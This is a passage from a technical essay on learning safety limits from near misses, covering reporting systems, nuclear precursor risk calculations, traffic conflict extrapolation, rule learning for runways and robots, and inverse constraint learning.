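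Eighteen of the 21 factors showed no significant difference. The other three were all more common in the serious events.

| Factor | Share of causes in injury events | Share of causes in near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reasoning in an unfamiliar situation | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| Training | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Procedures | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Wright calls this "qualified support", which seems fair, but the qualification matters because a test with only 17 injury events could easily have missed real differences. Wright also grouped the factors into four broad categories and found no significant difference in any. To avoid false positives from making four comparisons, she had lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Two of the categories had p-values of about 0.044 and 0.046, so they would have counted as different without that correction. The correction is standard, but a missed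 difference is the more worrying error here because the hypothesis is that no difference exists.

The three differences may also come from how people investigated the events. Formal inquiries looked into the serious ones, while drivers reported many of the near misses voluntarily. Wright suggests that managers find more failures of training and procedure because they tend to look for them. She also cites research in which people were poor at detecting their own reasoning errors, and a driver who never realises that he misjudged a situation can't report it.

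*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) repeated the exercise with Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, and found that accidents and near misses had the same patterns of causes. *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) studied 16 reports from the French air accident investigation bureau. For each event, it mapped what had contributed to the danger and what had protected against it, from the equipment up to the surrounding organisations.

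Contributory and protective factors were similar in average number and in the levels at which they arose, which Thoroman and colleagues count as support for the hypothesis. They add that near misses might differ from accidents and ordinary flights in the direction of the links between factors. This is a serious reservation, because two events can contain the same factors and still differ in whether the pilot's check came before or after the autopilot's error. The study also couldn't compare near misses directly with crashes, since all 16 events were near misses.

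A stronger test would be to remove some of the causes of one year's near misses at some sites but not at others, then count the accidents over the next few years. None of these three studies did that. They also worked with broad factors, which can hide differences that matter to an engineer. A sensor that responds late and a worn brake pad could both count as technical failures, but they need different repairs.

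### What the reports leave out

An event is recorded only if someone notices it, regards it as dangerous and decides to report it. NASA therefore treats its counts as minimums. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* quotes NASA's example of the 34,404 altitude overshoots that crews reported from 1988 to 1994. At least that many happened, but nobody knows how many more.

A change in the count is just as hard to interpret. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the fall isn't evidence of a matching improvement in safety. When reported violations declined in a scheme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, the foundation listed better safety as one possible reason but warned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025).

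What people already consider dangerous also affects which events they report and how they respond to the reports. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, worked with a colleague to analyse US airline records from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after accidents and after near misses with an obvious danger, but not after near misses that looked harmless, such as a problem with a cockpit display or a nuisance warning. People are most likely to dismiss events that point to unfamiliar hazards, even though a reporting system is supposed to reveal those hazards.

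*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) also showed that a near miss can make people less careful. Participants judged a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it had a serious problem and survived only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much more like the one whose mission succeeded than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on.

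An escape is usually only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the engineers aren't sure whether the cart has a 10% or a 1% chance of falling on each wet-floor run. Three runs in a row without a fall would happen 73% of the time in the first case and 97% in the second. That favours the lower risk by only about four to three, which is far too little evidence to justify relaxing.

Dillon and Tinsley later found, in experiments with Matthew Cronin, that people took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened. A report that "the cart stopped 10 cm from the edge" is much more likely to prompt a brake check than a report that "the cart stopped in time", though both may describe the same run.

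### Getting more events into the record

Protection from punishment is the oldest remedy for under-reporting, and the FAA's waiver is one form of it. The agency also used such protection in research on altitude errors at one airline. It offered pilots and controllers corrective action instead of action against their licences, as long as they hadn't grossly violated the rules or created a significant hazard (Flight Safety Foundation, 1993).

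Wright argues against guaranteed immunity because it gives everyone connected with an event a reason to file a report, so the count no longer reflects the number of events. The UK railway system that supplied her near misses keeps reporters' names confidential but lets managers discipline a driver if they learn of the event through normal channels. ASRS partly corrects the count by combining reports about the same event, but the corrected count doesn't show how many people would have stayed silent without the waiver.

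Regulators can also make reporting compulsory, and some lawmakers have begun to extend this duty to AI developers. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite give the example of a resolution advisory, an instruction from a plane's collision avoidance system to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Compulsory reporting works well for such an event because the equipment has already identified it, but less well for a moment of confusion that only the pilot knows about.

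Automatic recording doesn't depend on someone filing a report. PRISM's *SafetyWire* (2026) describes how the FAA has used AI tools since February 2025 to look for places where many helicopters and aeroplanes share the same airspace. Pilots had reported six near midair collisions at Burbank Airport in California since the start of 2021. The FAA lowered the traffic pattern at nearby Van Nuys by 200 feet to keep its planes away from Burbank arrivals. Early results showed fewer collision alerts, and in January 2026 the agency made the change permanent. If the FAA had relied on pilot reports alone, with only six in about five years, it would have had to wait a long time to see whether the change had worked.

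An automatic recorder captures only what someone has programmed it to look for, so it has the same weakness as a hazard list. A collision alert between aircraft would not have caught the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974. The FAA can use alerts to count how often two planes came too close, but it needs a pilot to report the cause, such as "one zero" sounding like "one one". Nuclear regulators use their event records differently, to calculate how near each event came to an accident.

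### Turning reports into rules that a machine can check

Even a complete file of reports doesn't give a machine a rule to follow. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) presents a system that writes such rules for airport runways. The system uses inductive logic programming, in which a program takes examples and background facts and searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

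The positive examples come from crash and incident reports in an FAA database separate from ASRS. A language model turns each report into simple facts, such as which aircraft was landing and on which runway. The negative examples come from routine traffic, and a second model extracts the same kind of facts from aircraft tracks drawn on airport images. Experts fixed the vocabulary in advance at 13 predicates, the basic properties and relations that a rule can use.

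The routine traffic stops the program from drawing rules that are far too broad. Suppose a report describes aircraft A crossing runway 31L while aircraft B lands on it. Three rules would all fit:

- A and B are in danger if B is landing on any runway.
- A and B are in danger if A is crossing any runway.
- A and B are in danger if B is landing on a runway and A is crossing the same one.

More reports of the same kind would not help to choose between them, because all three fit every such report. Now add an ordinary scene in which one aircraft crosses 31R while another lands on the parallel runway 31L. Nothing is wrong, but the first two rules would call it dangerous, so the program has to discard them. The third survives, and it is one of the rules that World2Rules actually learned:

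collision(A, B) if landing_runway(B, R) and cross_runway(A, R)

R stands for any runway, and because it appears in both conditions, both must refer to the same runway. Winston's teacher chose each contrast on purpose, but nobody selects the routine scenes for World2Rules, and they needn't come from the same airport or date as the reports.

Because the extracted facts contain mistakes, the system first pairs each report with a routine scene and checks that some rule can separate the two. It then merges the pairs one at a time, checking that a single set of rules can explain the new pair and everything already accepted. If no set can, the system drops examples from the new pair until the conflict disappears, or drops the whole pair. Finally, it deletes any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many positive examples as the best-supported rule.

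Wang and colleagues tested the system on 38 runway scenarios, 28 of them real, containing 44 dangerous examples and 44 safe ones. From 300 reports, the system learned 15 rules, which caught 39 of the 44 dangerous examples (88.6%) and raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed dangers and false alarms into one number, was 94.0%. A language model (GPT-4o) that wrote rules directly from the reports scored 70.4%, and logic programming without the repeated consistency checks scored 50.8%. When the system learned from only 10 reports, it caught 36.4% of the dangerous examples.

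This is a strong result for a first test of rules that a person can read and a computer can check, but it doesn't show how well the rules would work at an operating airport. Even if the 44 safe examples were a random sample of normal traffic, a perfect score on them would be consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 6.6%, which controllers couldn't tolerate. Wang and colleagues also entered the facts for the test scenarios by hand, so the score doesn't include errors that a camera or a language model would make in live use.

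The method's design also leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the 13 predicates could express every test scenario by writing their own rules with them, which got a perfect score. But learned rules can't include a danger that depends on something no predicate describes, such as ice on the runway. The rules also don't capture how a situation develops over time, so they can't distinguish a landing aircraft that still has room to go around from one that no longer does. The last step can also remove rules for hazards that are real but rare. If the best-supported rule explains 100 examples, a rule that explains 19 is dropped.

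The assumption that routine traffic is safe may be the most troublesome. Some routine scenes could be near misses that nobody noticed. If one enters the system early, the system counts it as proof that the pattern is harmless, and may then reject a later report of the same pattern because the two conflict. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made the same mistake.

### Rules and tests from hospital injury records

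Reports about runways are of little use to a household robot, and there are too few robot accidents to learn from. In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used hospital reports of injuries that didn't involve robots, along with images of real scenes, to build a set of tests called ASIMOV. They also had a language model write safety rules for robots from such data and amend them when the rules led to poor answers in new situations. With the best of these generated rules, a model's judgements matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with rules written by people.

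The second version of the tests, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), draws on records from about 100 US hospital emergency departments, which log some 500,000 injuries a year, each with a short description. In one case, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A language model turns each record into a scenario and proposes something a robot might do, such as telling the grandmother. The model under test must name the most likely injury, judge how severe it would be and decide whether the action would help. Five people answer the same questions, and their responses serve as the correct answers.

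On 319 written scenarios, the best models of September 2025 named the right type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were weaker at judging actions, with top scores of 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity of the remaining risk. A robot needs to judge actions more than it needs to name injuries, because it has to choose what to do.

Jindal and colleagues also made 287 short videos in which a safe situation turns into an injury, and asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented it. That is, in effect, the moment the situation enters the unsafe set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. An error of that size could take up all the time available to help someone falling off a ladder.

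Models given the right rule didn't always apply it. In a third set of tests, Jindal and colleagues told models about a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. A model further trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning about such limits did better than all of them.

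Hospital records are a good source of rare household dangers, but they contain only cases in which someone got hurt. They omit near misses, such as a child whose grandmother took a pill away in time. Jindal and colleagues also removed written scenarios on which their five raters disagreed too much. This makes the correct answers more reliable, but it probably removes many of the cases closest to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a robot would most need help.

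## From near misses to the probability of an accident

A report can show that an event was dangerous without showing how dangerous it was. If the cart's distance sensor failed for an hour on Monday and its brakes were 10% weaker than normal all last month, the engineers need to know which problem brought it closer to a fall. Nuclear regulators use a model of the plant to calculate the probability of an accident that didn't happen, while traffic engineers extrapolate it from many measured encounters.

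### What else would have had to fail

In 1978 a committee reviewing an early study of reactor risk recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) apply the study's methods to real events. The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. The program's analysts take whatever failed in an event as given, then calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too, leaving the reactor core damaged.

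They do this with a computer model of each plant. The model's event trees trace what could follow from a starting event, such as losing grid power, depending on which protections work. Its fault trees break each protection down into the pumps, valves, breakers and human actions it relies on.

Here is a much simplified example with invented numbers. A plant has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 3% of the time. It also has a steam-driven pump that fails 5% of the time and a crew with a 10% chance of not restoring power soon enough. The core is damaged only if all of these fail. One day a storm cuts off the grid while one generator is in pieces for maintenance. The analyst sets the probabilities of those two events to 1:

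1 × 1 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00015

That is about one in 6,700. With both generators ready, the same storm would have had a core damage probability of 0.0000045, or one in 220,000. The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If one batch of bad fuel could stop both generators, the estimate of one in 220,000 would be much too low.

A second calculation covers equipment that was broken while nothing else went wrong. Suppose one generator was useless for three months but the grid stayed up. If the grid fails once in 25 years on average, the chance of a failure in those three months was about 0.01. The broken generator therefore raised the probability of core damage by

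0.01 × (0.00015 − 0.0000045) ≈ 0.0000015

which is a hundred times lower than the first result, because no storm came. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts do both calculations if a reactor shut down while equipment was out of order, and keep the higher result.

An event counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. The threshold can be higher for events that start with a shutdown, because they must also be at least as risky as certain serious losses of cooling at the same plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut grid power to some of its safety equipment. The result was 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count as a precursor.

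The program's best-known case is from 2002, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Coolant had leaked through cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel and corroded the steel. If the lid had given way, pumps would have had to replace the lost coolant, eventually by drawing spilled water back from a sump. But debris could have clogged the sump's screens, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating the water. These defects made a leak more likely and the response to it less reliable, so assessing them one at a time would have understated the danger. The NRC analysed them together and estimated that operating the plant in that condition had raised the probability of core damage over the period by 6 in 1,000.

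As of July 2024, Davis-Besse was the most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list. The NRC said that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met the criteria for its annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, which includes significant precursors.

Lesser precursors occur every year. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes how screening cut the 165 event reports for 2024 to 24, of which nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding with no event report. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) had counted 138 for the decade to 2018.

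The probabilities also show that two of the 74 precursors, both losses of grid power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A plain count would not reveal this, and a manager who treated all 74 alike would have spent most of the effort on the 72 that made up the other 35%.

### Can the calculation reveal an unlisted accident?

The calculation covers only accident sequences already in the plant's model. If an event exposes a sequence that the model lacks, the result will be too low until somebody adds the sequence.

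The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017 and added high winds in 2020. Before December 2017, the risk estimate for a broken pump usually left out the chance that an earthquake would strike while the pump was out of order. The same fault could therefore get a higher estimate in 2021 than in 2015 with no change in the plant. As of 2024, most of the models still left out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts had to judge those risks more roughly.

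The method works better with unlisted causes. At the Hatch plant in Georgia in 1985, maintenance work accidentally set off a water-spray system in the control room's ventilation. Water fell from a vent onto an electronics panel, and a relief valve opened. One system for pumping coolant into the reactor then failed, and another was unavailable. A hazard list would probably not include water dripping from an air vent onto that panel. But plant models ordinarily include stuck valves and failed pumps, so analysts could still calculate what the event might have led to, and it qualified as a significant precursor.

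The analysts have to identify new kinds of accident themselves. They compare each event with the model, look for anything it leaves out and change it if necessary. Most of the screening criteria name specific failures, but one covers any event that a reviewer thinks, from experience, could have led to core damage.

Both annual reports state that the program found no new ways for components to fail. That may well be true after decades of experience with similar reactors, but the finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because screening mostly selects events that involve equipment and failures the NRC already considers important.

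Nobody can check the probabilities directly either, because too few reactors have been damaged to show whether events the NRC rates at 6 in 1,000 lead to core damage that often. Road crashes are common enough to allow that kind of check.

### Measuring how close two road users came

Traffic researchers call a close encounter a conflict and have two main ways to measure one. One is time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a car travelling at 15 m/s is 10 m behind one travelling at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If the two are not on course to collide, the value is infinite. The value changes during an encounter, so researchers usually keep the lowest one.

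Post-encroachment time is the time between the first road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the second one entering it. If a cyclist clears the crossing point 0.8 seconds before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds.

The two measures can give conflicting results for the same event. Suppose the driver sees the cyclist late, brakes hard, stops just short and waits 5 seconds before moving on. The post-encroachment time is more than 5 seconds, which suggests little danger, but the time to collision just before the driver braked may have been half a second. However, time to collision depends on a prediction that the driver then proved wrong, while post-encroachment time records what happened. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) criticizes such measures more generally for basing risk scores on assumptions about motion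 instead of observed collisions.

Researchers often count an encounter as a serious conflict if the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds or less. This count identifies near misses, but it doesn't show how likely a crash is, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. An intersection with 200 conflicts a day might have a crash every month or every ten years.

### Extrapolating to contact

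Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Traffic researchers use it to estimate how often near misses would become collisions.

They can choose the encounters in two ways. In the block maxima approach, they divide the record into equal blocks of time, such as hours, and keep the closest encounter from each. In the peaks over threshold approach, they keep every encounter closer than some limit. Either way, they fit a curve to the selected values and extend it to the point of contact.

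For block maxima, it helps to put a minus sign in front of the time to collision, so that closer encounters have higher values and contact is at zero. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large block follows a distribution with three parameters. The location μ shows roughly where the values cluster, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly the extreme end tails off. The probability of a crash in one block is then

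1 − exp( −[1 + ξ(0 − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) )

Suppose the location is −1.5 seconds and the scale is 0.3 seconds. Contact is then 1.5/0.3 = 5 scale units beyond the location. If the shape is 0, the crash probability is 1 − exp(−e⁻⁵), or about 0.0067. If the shape is −0.1, the square bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and raising that to the tenth power gives a crash probability of about 0.001. If the shape is −0.2, the bracket is zero, so the curve ends exactly at contact and the crash probability is zero.

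| Shape | Closest encounter in a typical block | Closest encounter in the worst 1 block in 20 | Chance of a crash per block | Crashes expected in 1,000 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.39 s | 0.61 s or less | 0.0067 | about 7 |
| −0.1 | 1.39 s | 0.73 s or less | 0.001 | about 1 |
| −0.2 | 1.39 s | 0.83 s or less | 0 | 0 |

The three curves differ noticeably only in the rarest blocks, and 40 hours of video would contain about two of those. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the shape parameter, which is the one the data constrain least.

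Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, show that the threshold approach can give unstable results. They applied it to simulated traffic at five intersections in Leeds, England, and ran each simulation five times for an hour. At one intersection, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five runs, although the road, traffic volume and simulated drivers' behaviour were the same. At another, averaging the estimates from the separate runs gave 1.79 crashes a year, but combining the data from all five before fitting the curve gave 0.01.

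The extrapolation also relies on a version of the common cause hypothesis, because crashes have to lie on the same curve as near misses. Drivers who notice a danger late and brake hard produce many close encounters and a few crashes, which suits the method. A driver who has fallen asleep may go straight from ordinary driving to a crash. If most crashes at an intersection happened that way, the estimated crash probability would be wrong even if the curve fit the near misses perfectly.

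### Checking the estimates against real crashes

In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, Songchitruksa and Tarko report an early test at intersections with traffic lights in Indiana. They filmed eight hours of traffic at each intersection, measured post-encroachment times frame by frame and used extreme value theory to estimate how often vehicles on crossing paths would collide. They call the relationship between these estimates and recorded crashes promising, but eight hours was too short and the uncertainty was large. In a simulation, they found that a few weeks of observation would give estimates about as precise as three years of crash counts, which would help a city find out much sooner whether a new junction is safe.

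Liu and colleagues compared their estimates for Leeds with police records from 2021 to 2023. One of their simulators used fixed driving rules, and its conflicts gave estimates that were zero or statistically invalid. The other used a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. All five of its estimates fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the real crash rates when they averaged the separate runs, but only three did when they combined the runs before estimating.

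Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the intersections averaged only about one crash a year each and the intervals are therefore wide. For an intersection with three crashes in three years, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have scored five out of five. Still, the method used no crash records and gave its highest estimate to the intersection that had the most crashes. But Liu and colleagues also scaled up a simulated morning rush hour to every hour of the year, which should make the estimates too high.

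The machine-learning simulator also produced some crashes, but they were useless for estimating how often real ones happen. Scaled up to a year, they came to 1,752 at one intersection, 47,304 at another and none at the other three. Liu and colleagues think this is because the training data contained many conflicts but hardly any crashes, so the model had learned only how drivers avoid crashing.

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) tested a cruder measure, hard braking, on a much larger scale. It compared ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia with recent records of hard braking from cars connected to Google's Android Auto. Hard braking showed up on 18 times as many stretches of road as reported crashes did. Stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes, even after adjusting for the type of road, the number of lanes and the presence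 of ramps. At one junction between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard over 70 times as often as the average for California's freeways.

That makes hard braking a useful way to find dangerous roads, but it can't easily be converted into a number of crashes. The coefficient linking it to the crash rate was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California, so an engineer who applied Virginia's formula in California would get badly wrong estimates of the crash rate. The Californian data covers about 100,000 stretches of road, and with that many, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant.

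### Learning risk from ordinary driving

A yearly crash estimate can help a city decide which junction to rebuild, but controlling a car safely requires an estimate of the danger it is in now. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* describes work by Anis and colleagues that comes closer to providing one. They used data from automated vehicles' own sensors to estimate short-term crash risk on major roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. According to the review, the result is still a statistical estimate, not an objective or constraint that a controller could use.

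Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, propose a moment-to-moment measure of collision risk that needs no examples labelled as crashes or as risky. Their model learns from ordinary driving how much space road users usually leave each other in a given situation, and treats an unusually small space as a sign of risk. For example, it would rate four metres between two cars as normal in a slow queue but dangerous at motorway speed, where hardly anyone drives that close.

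This approach has the advantage of needing no fixed cutoff such as 1.5 seconds. Jiao argues in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions* that no hard boundary separates conflicts from safe interactions, and that encounters without a collision provide more information about collision risk than collisions do. Part of the reason is that such encounters are far more common.

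*Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, reports a test on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. A basic version of the measure, which used only the vehicles' motion at each instant, scored 0.9 out of a possible 1 for the area under the precision–recall curve. This score combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of dangerous moments the model detected. The median warning left 2.6 seconds to prevent a collision. Adding information about the surroundings and the preceding seconds improved the results, and the measure outperformed existing ones in rear-end, merging and turning situations.

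A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 2.1 seconds to stop. An automatic brake could therefore stop the car within a 2.6-second warning, but a driver who took one second to react would still be moving when the 2.6 seconds ended.

The test events included near-crashes as well as crashes, so a high score partly shows that the model agrees with whoever decided what counted as a near-crash. We can learn less from it about how often such situations end in a collision.

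### Each margin covers one kind of harm

All these methods start with someone choosing what to measure, and that choice assumes a particular harm. The NRC's program measures the probability of core damage. In 2024 inspectors made a security-related finding at the Millstone plant in Connecticut and gave it the same severity rating as most of that year's precursors. The program left the finding out because it didn't make core damage more likely.

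Traffic researchers likewise choose a measure to suit the kind of crash they have in mind. *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* estimates head-on collisions, so it uses the time to collision with the oncoming vehicle. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* covers lane-change crashes and uses post-encroachment times. Neither measure would detect a car about to leave an empty road and hit a pole. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) fills part of this gap by adding near misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure, but only because its authors had thought of that kind of crash.

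The usual measures also don't reflect how bad the crash would be. A car half a second from a gentle bump in a car park has the same time to collision as one half a second from hitting a pedestrian at 15 m/s. Jiao argues that estimating the likelihood of a collision should take priority over estimating its severity. That makes sense for a warning system, but a car that has to choose between two possible collisions needs both estimates.

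This problem remains even when a model learns from unlabelled driving data and needs no crash labels. Jiao and colleagues' model still measures the space between road users, so a loose load on the car's own roof shouldn't change its output.

The cart's engineers are in the same position. If they record the cart's distance from the edge on 10,000 runs, they may get an excellent estimate of how often it will fall. But that record wouldn't help them estimate how often it will run over someone's foot. To do that, they would first have to think of that hazard and measure the cart's distance from people's feet.

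## Inferring constraints from what careful demonstrators avoid

Engineers who never thought of people's feet as a hazard could still learn about it by watching a skilled driver steer the cart. If she keeps taking a longer route around the packing tables, where people stand, she probably has a reason to avoid the shorter one. Inverse constraint learning automates this kind of reasoning by using records of careful behaviour to infer which states or actions the demonstrator was avoiding.

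### From rewards to constraints

The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. The maximum entropy approach, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) summarises, deals with this by matching the demonstrations on average and assuming as little as possible otherwise. It makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a demonstrator usually takes good paths and occasionally worse ones.

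Inverse constraint learning infers what a demonstrator treated as forbidden, usually on the assumption that the engineers already know the reward. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a friend who makes toast in your kitchen. You would be surprised if the friend broke your plates, even though you never mentioned them. Other constraints are familiar but hard to write down, such as the gap that drivers leave when they merge on a motorway, which depends on speed, traffic and weather (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

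### Hazards show up only where there was temptation

Suppose two routes lead from the loading bay to a shelf, and the reward is minus the number of steps. The probability that the driver takes a given route is then

P(route) = exp(−length) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−length) over all the routes open to her. If one route has 4 steps and the other has 5, she should take the longer one about 27% of the time. In ten demonstrations, she takes it every time. If nothing forbids the shortcut, the chance of this is 0.27 to the tenth power, or about 2 in a million. If something does forbid the shortcut, the chance is 1, because only one route is left. A constraint is therefore a far better explanation.

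Now suppose she takes a 4-step route ten times and never takes an 8-step one. Without any constraint, she would choose the shorter route about 98% of the time, so the chance of ten in a row is about 83%. If the longer route were off limits, that chance would rise only to 100%. The last column below shows how her choices change the estimate of an engineer who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the longer route is off limits.

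| Route taken | Route never taken | Chance of this if nothing is forbidden | Probability of a constraint afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 4 steps | 2 in a million | 99.98% |
| 4 steps | 8 steps | 83% | 1.2% |

The ten demonstrations would look the same even if the 8-step route ran along a sheer drop, because demonstrations reveal a hazard only where the demonstrator had something to gain by risking it.

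In theory, more demonstrations would solve this. If nothing forbade the 8-step route, the formula gives a one in 76 million chance that the driver would make 1,000 trips without taking it. But that calculation assumes that a driver with no constraint would take this pointless detour about once in every 56 trips, and a driver who knows the building might never take it.

### Finding the likeliest constraint

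Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The engineers supply a model of the environment, a reward and a set of demonstrations. They also supply a list of candidate constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature, such as a type of floor. The algorithm then works as follows:

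1. Predict how an agent would behave without any of the candidate constraints, and calculate what share of its paths would break each one.
2. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks.
3. Add the remaining candidate that would rule out the largest share of the predicted paths.
4. Update the predictions and repeat, until another constraint would barely improve the match with the demonstrations.

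Step 3 picks the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely. The joint probability of N demonstrations is the product of their exp(−length) terms, divided by Z to the power N. A constraint that no demonstration breaks doesn't change the product, but it lowers Z by removing routes. Z falls most when the removed routes have the highest total probability. In the shortcut example, it falls from 0.025 to 0.0067.

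Without the stopping rule in step 4, the algorithm could forbid nearly everything the demonstrators happened not to do. Adding constraints one at a time may also miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints their algorithm chooses rule out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

The first test used a 9-by-9 grid, with 100 simulated demonstrations of going from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The constraints the method inferred were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was weak evidence of a ban.

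In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already learned a reward from people crossing the same floor when it was empty, so the algorithm only had to infer what had changed. It correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three empty ones.

The results also depend on how consistent the demonstrator is. Scobee and Sastry multiply the reward by a number β, which is 1 in the route example and lower for someone who chooses more erratically. If β were 0.1, a driver with no constraint would take the 8-step route about 40% of the time and have a 0.6% chance of avoiding it ten times in a row. An algorithm that underestimates how reliably drivers choose short routes will therefore infer constraints when drivers are simply avoiding longer routes.

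### A game between two players

Checking candidates one by one doesn't work for a robot with dozens of continuously changing joint angles and speeds. Kim and colleagues instead set up a game between two learning algorithms. The policy player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then chooses the constraint c that maximises

average over i of [ J(πᵢ, c) − J(π_E, c) ]

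where J(π, c) is the total cost of policy π under constraint c, the πᵢ are the policy player's attempts so far, and π_E is the expert's policy. A good constraint is thus expensive for the learner but cheap for the expert.

In the warehouse, the policy player would first take the shortcut. The constraint player would penalize the shortcut because the driver never goes there. The policy player would then look for the next most rewarding route, and the game would continue until the policy player could no longer earn more reward than the driver by doing something she avoids. Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert's and is almost as safe.

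With only one task, the constraint player can win by forbidding too much. Learning algorithms usually explore partly at random, so the policy player visits many states that the expert doesn't, and the constraint player gains by forbidding them all. If the friend in the kitchen only ever makes toast, the learned constraint may forbid opening the fridge. Kim and colleagues therefore use demonstrations of several tasks and require a single constraint to fit them all. If one demonstration includes fetching milk, a ban on opening the fridge would penalise the expert too.

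They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so carried a penalty the learner couldn't see. The algorithm learned nonexistent walls from the demonstrations of one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten didn't work either. The algorithm approximately recovered the maze when it learned from all ten tasks together.

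A map of forbidden states can't express a rule that depends on the order of events, such as "wait until the light turns green". Cho, Jang and Park (2025) extend the game to such rules in *ILCL*. Their constraint player writes logical formulas about order and timing, then recombines and mutates them to search for one that every demonstration satisfies and the policy player's attempts break. They used a formula learned this way on a real robot that had to keep a peg touching a shallow hole while inserting it, including when the hole was at an angle the demonstrations hadn't covered.

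### What the learned constraint describes

It would be natural to expect these methods to recover the failure set, but Qadri and colleagues prove that they recover the unsafe set.

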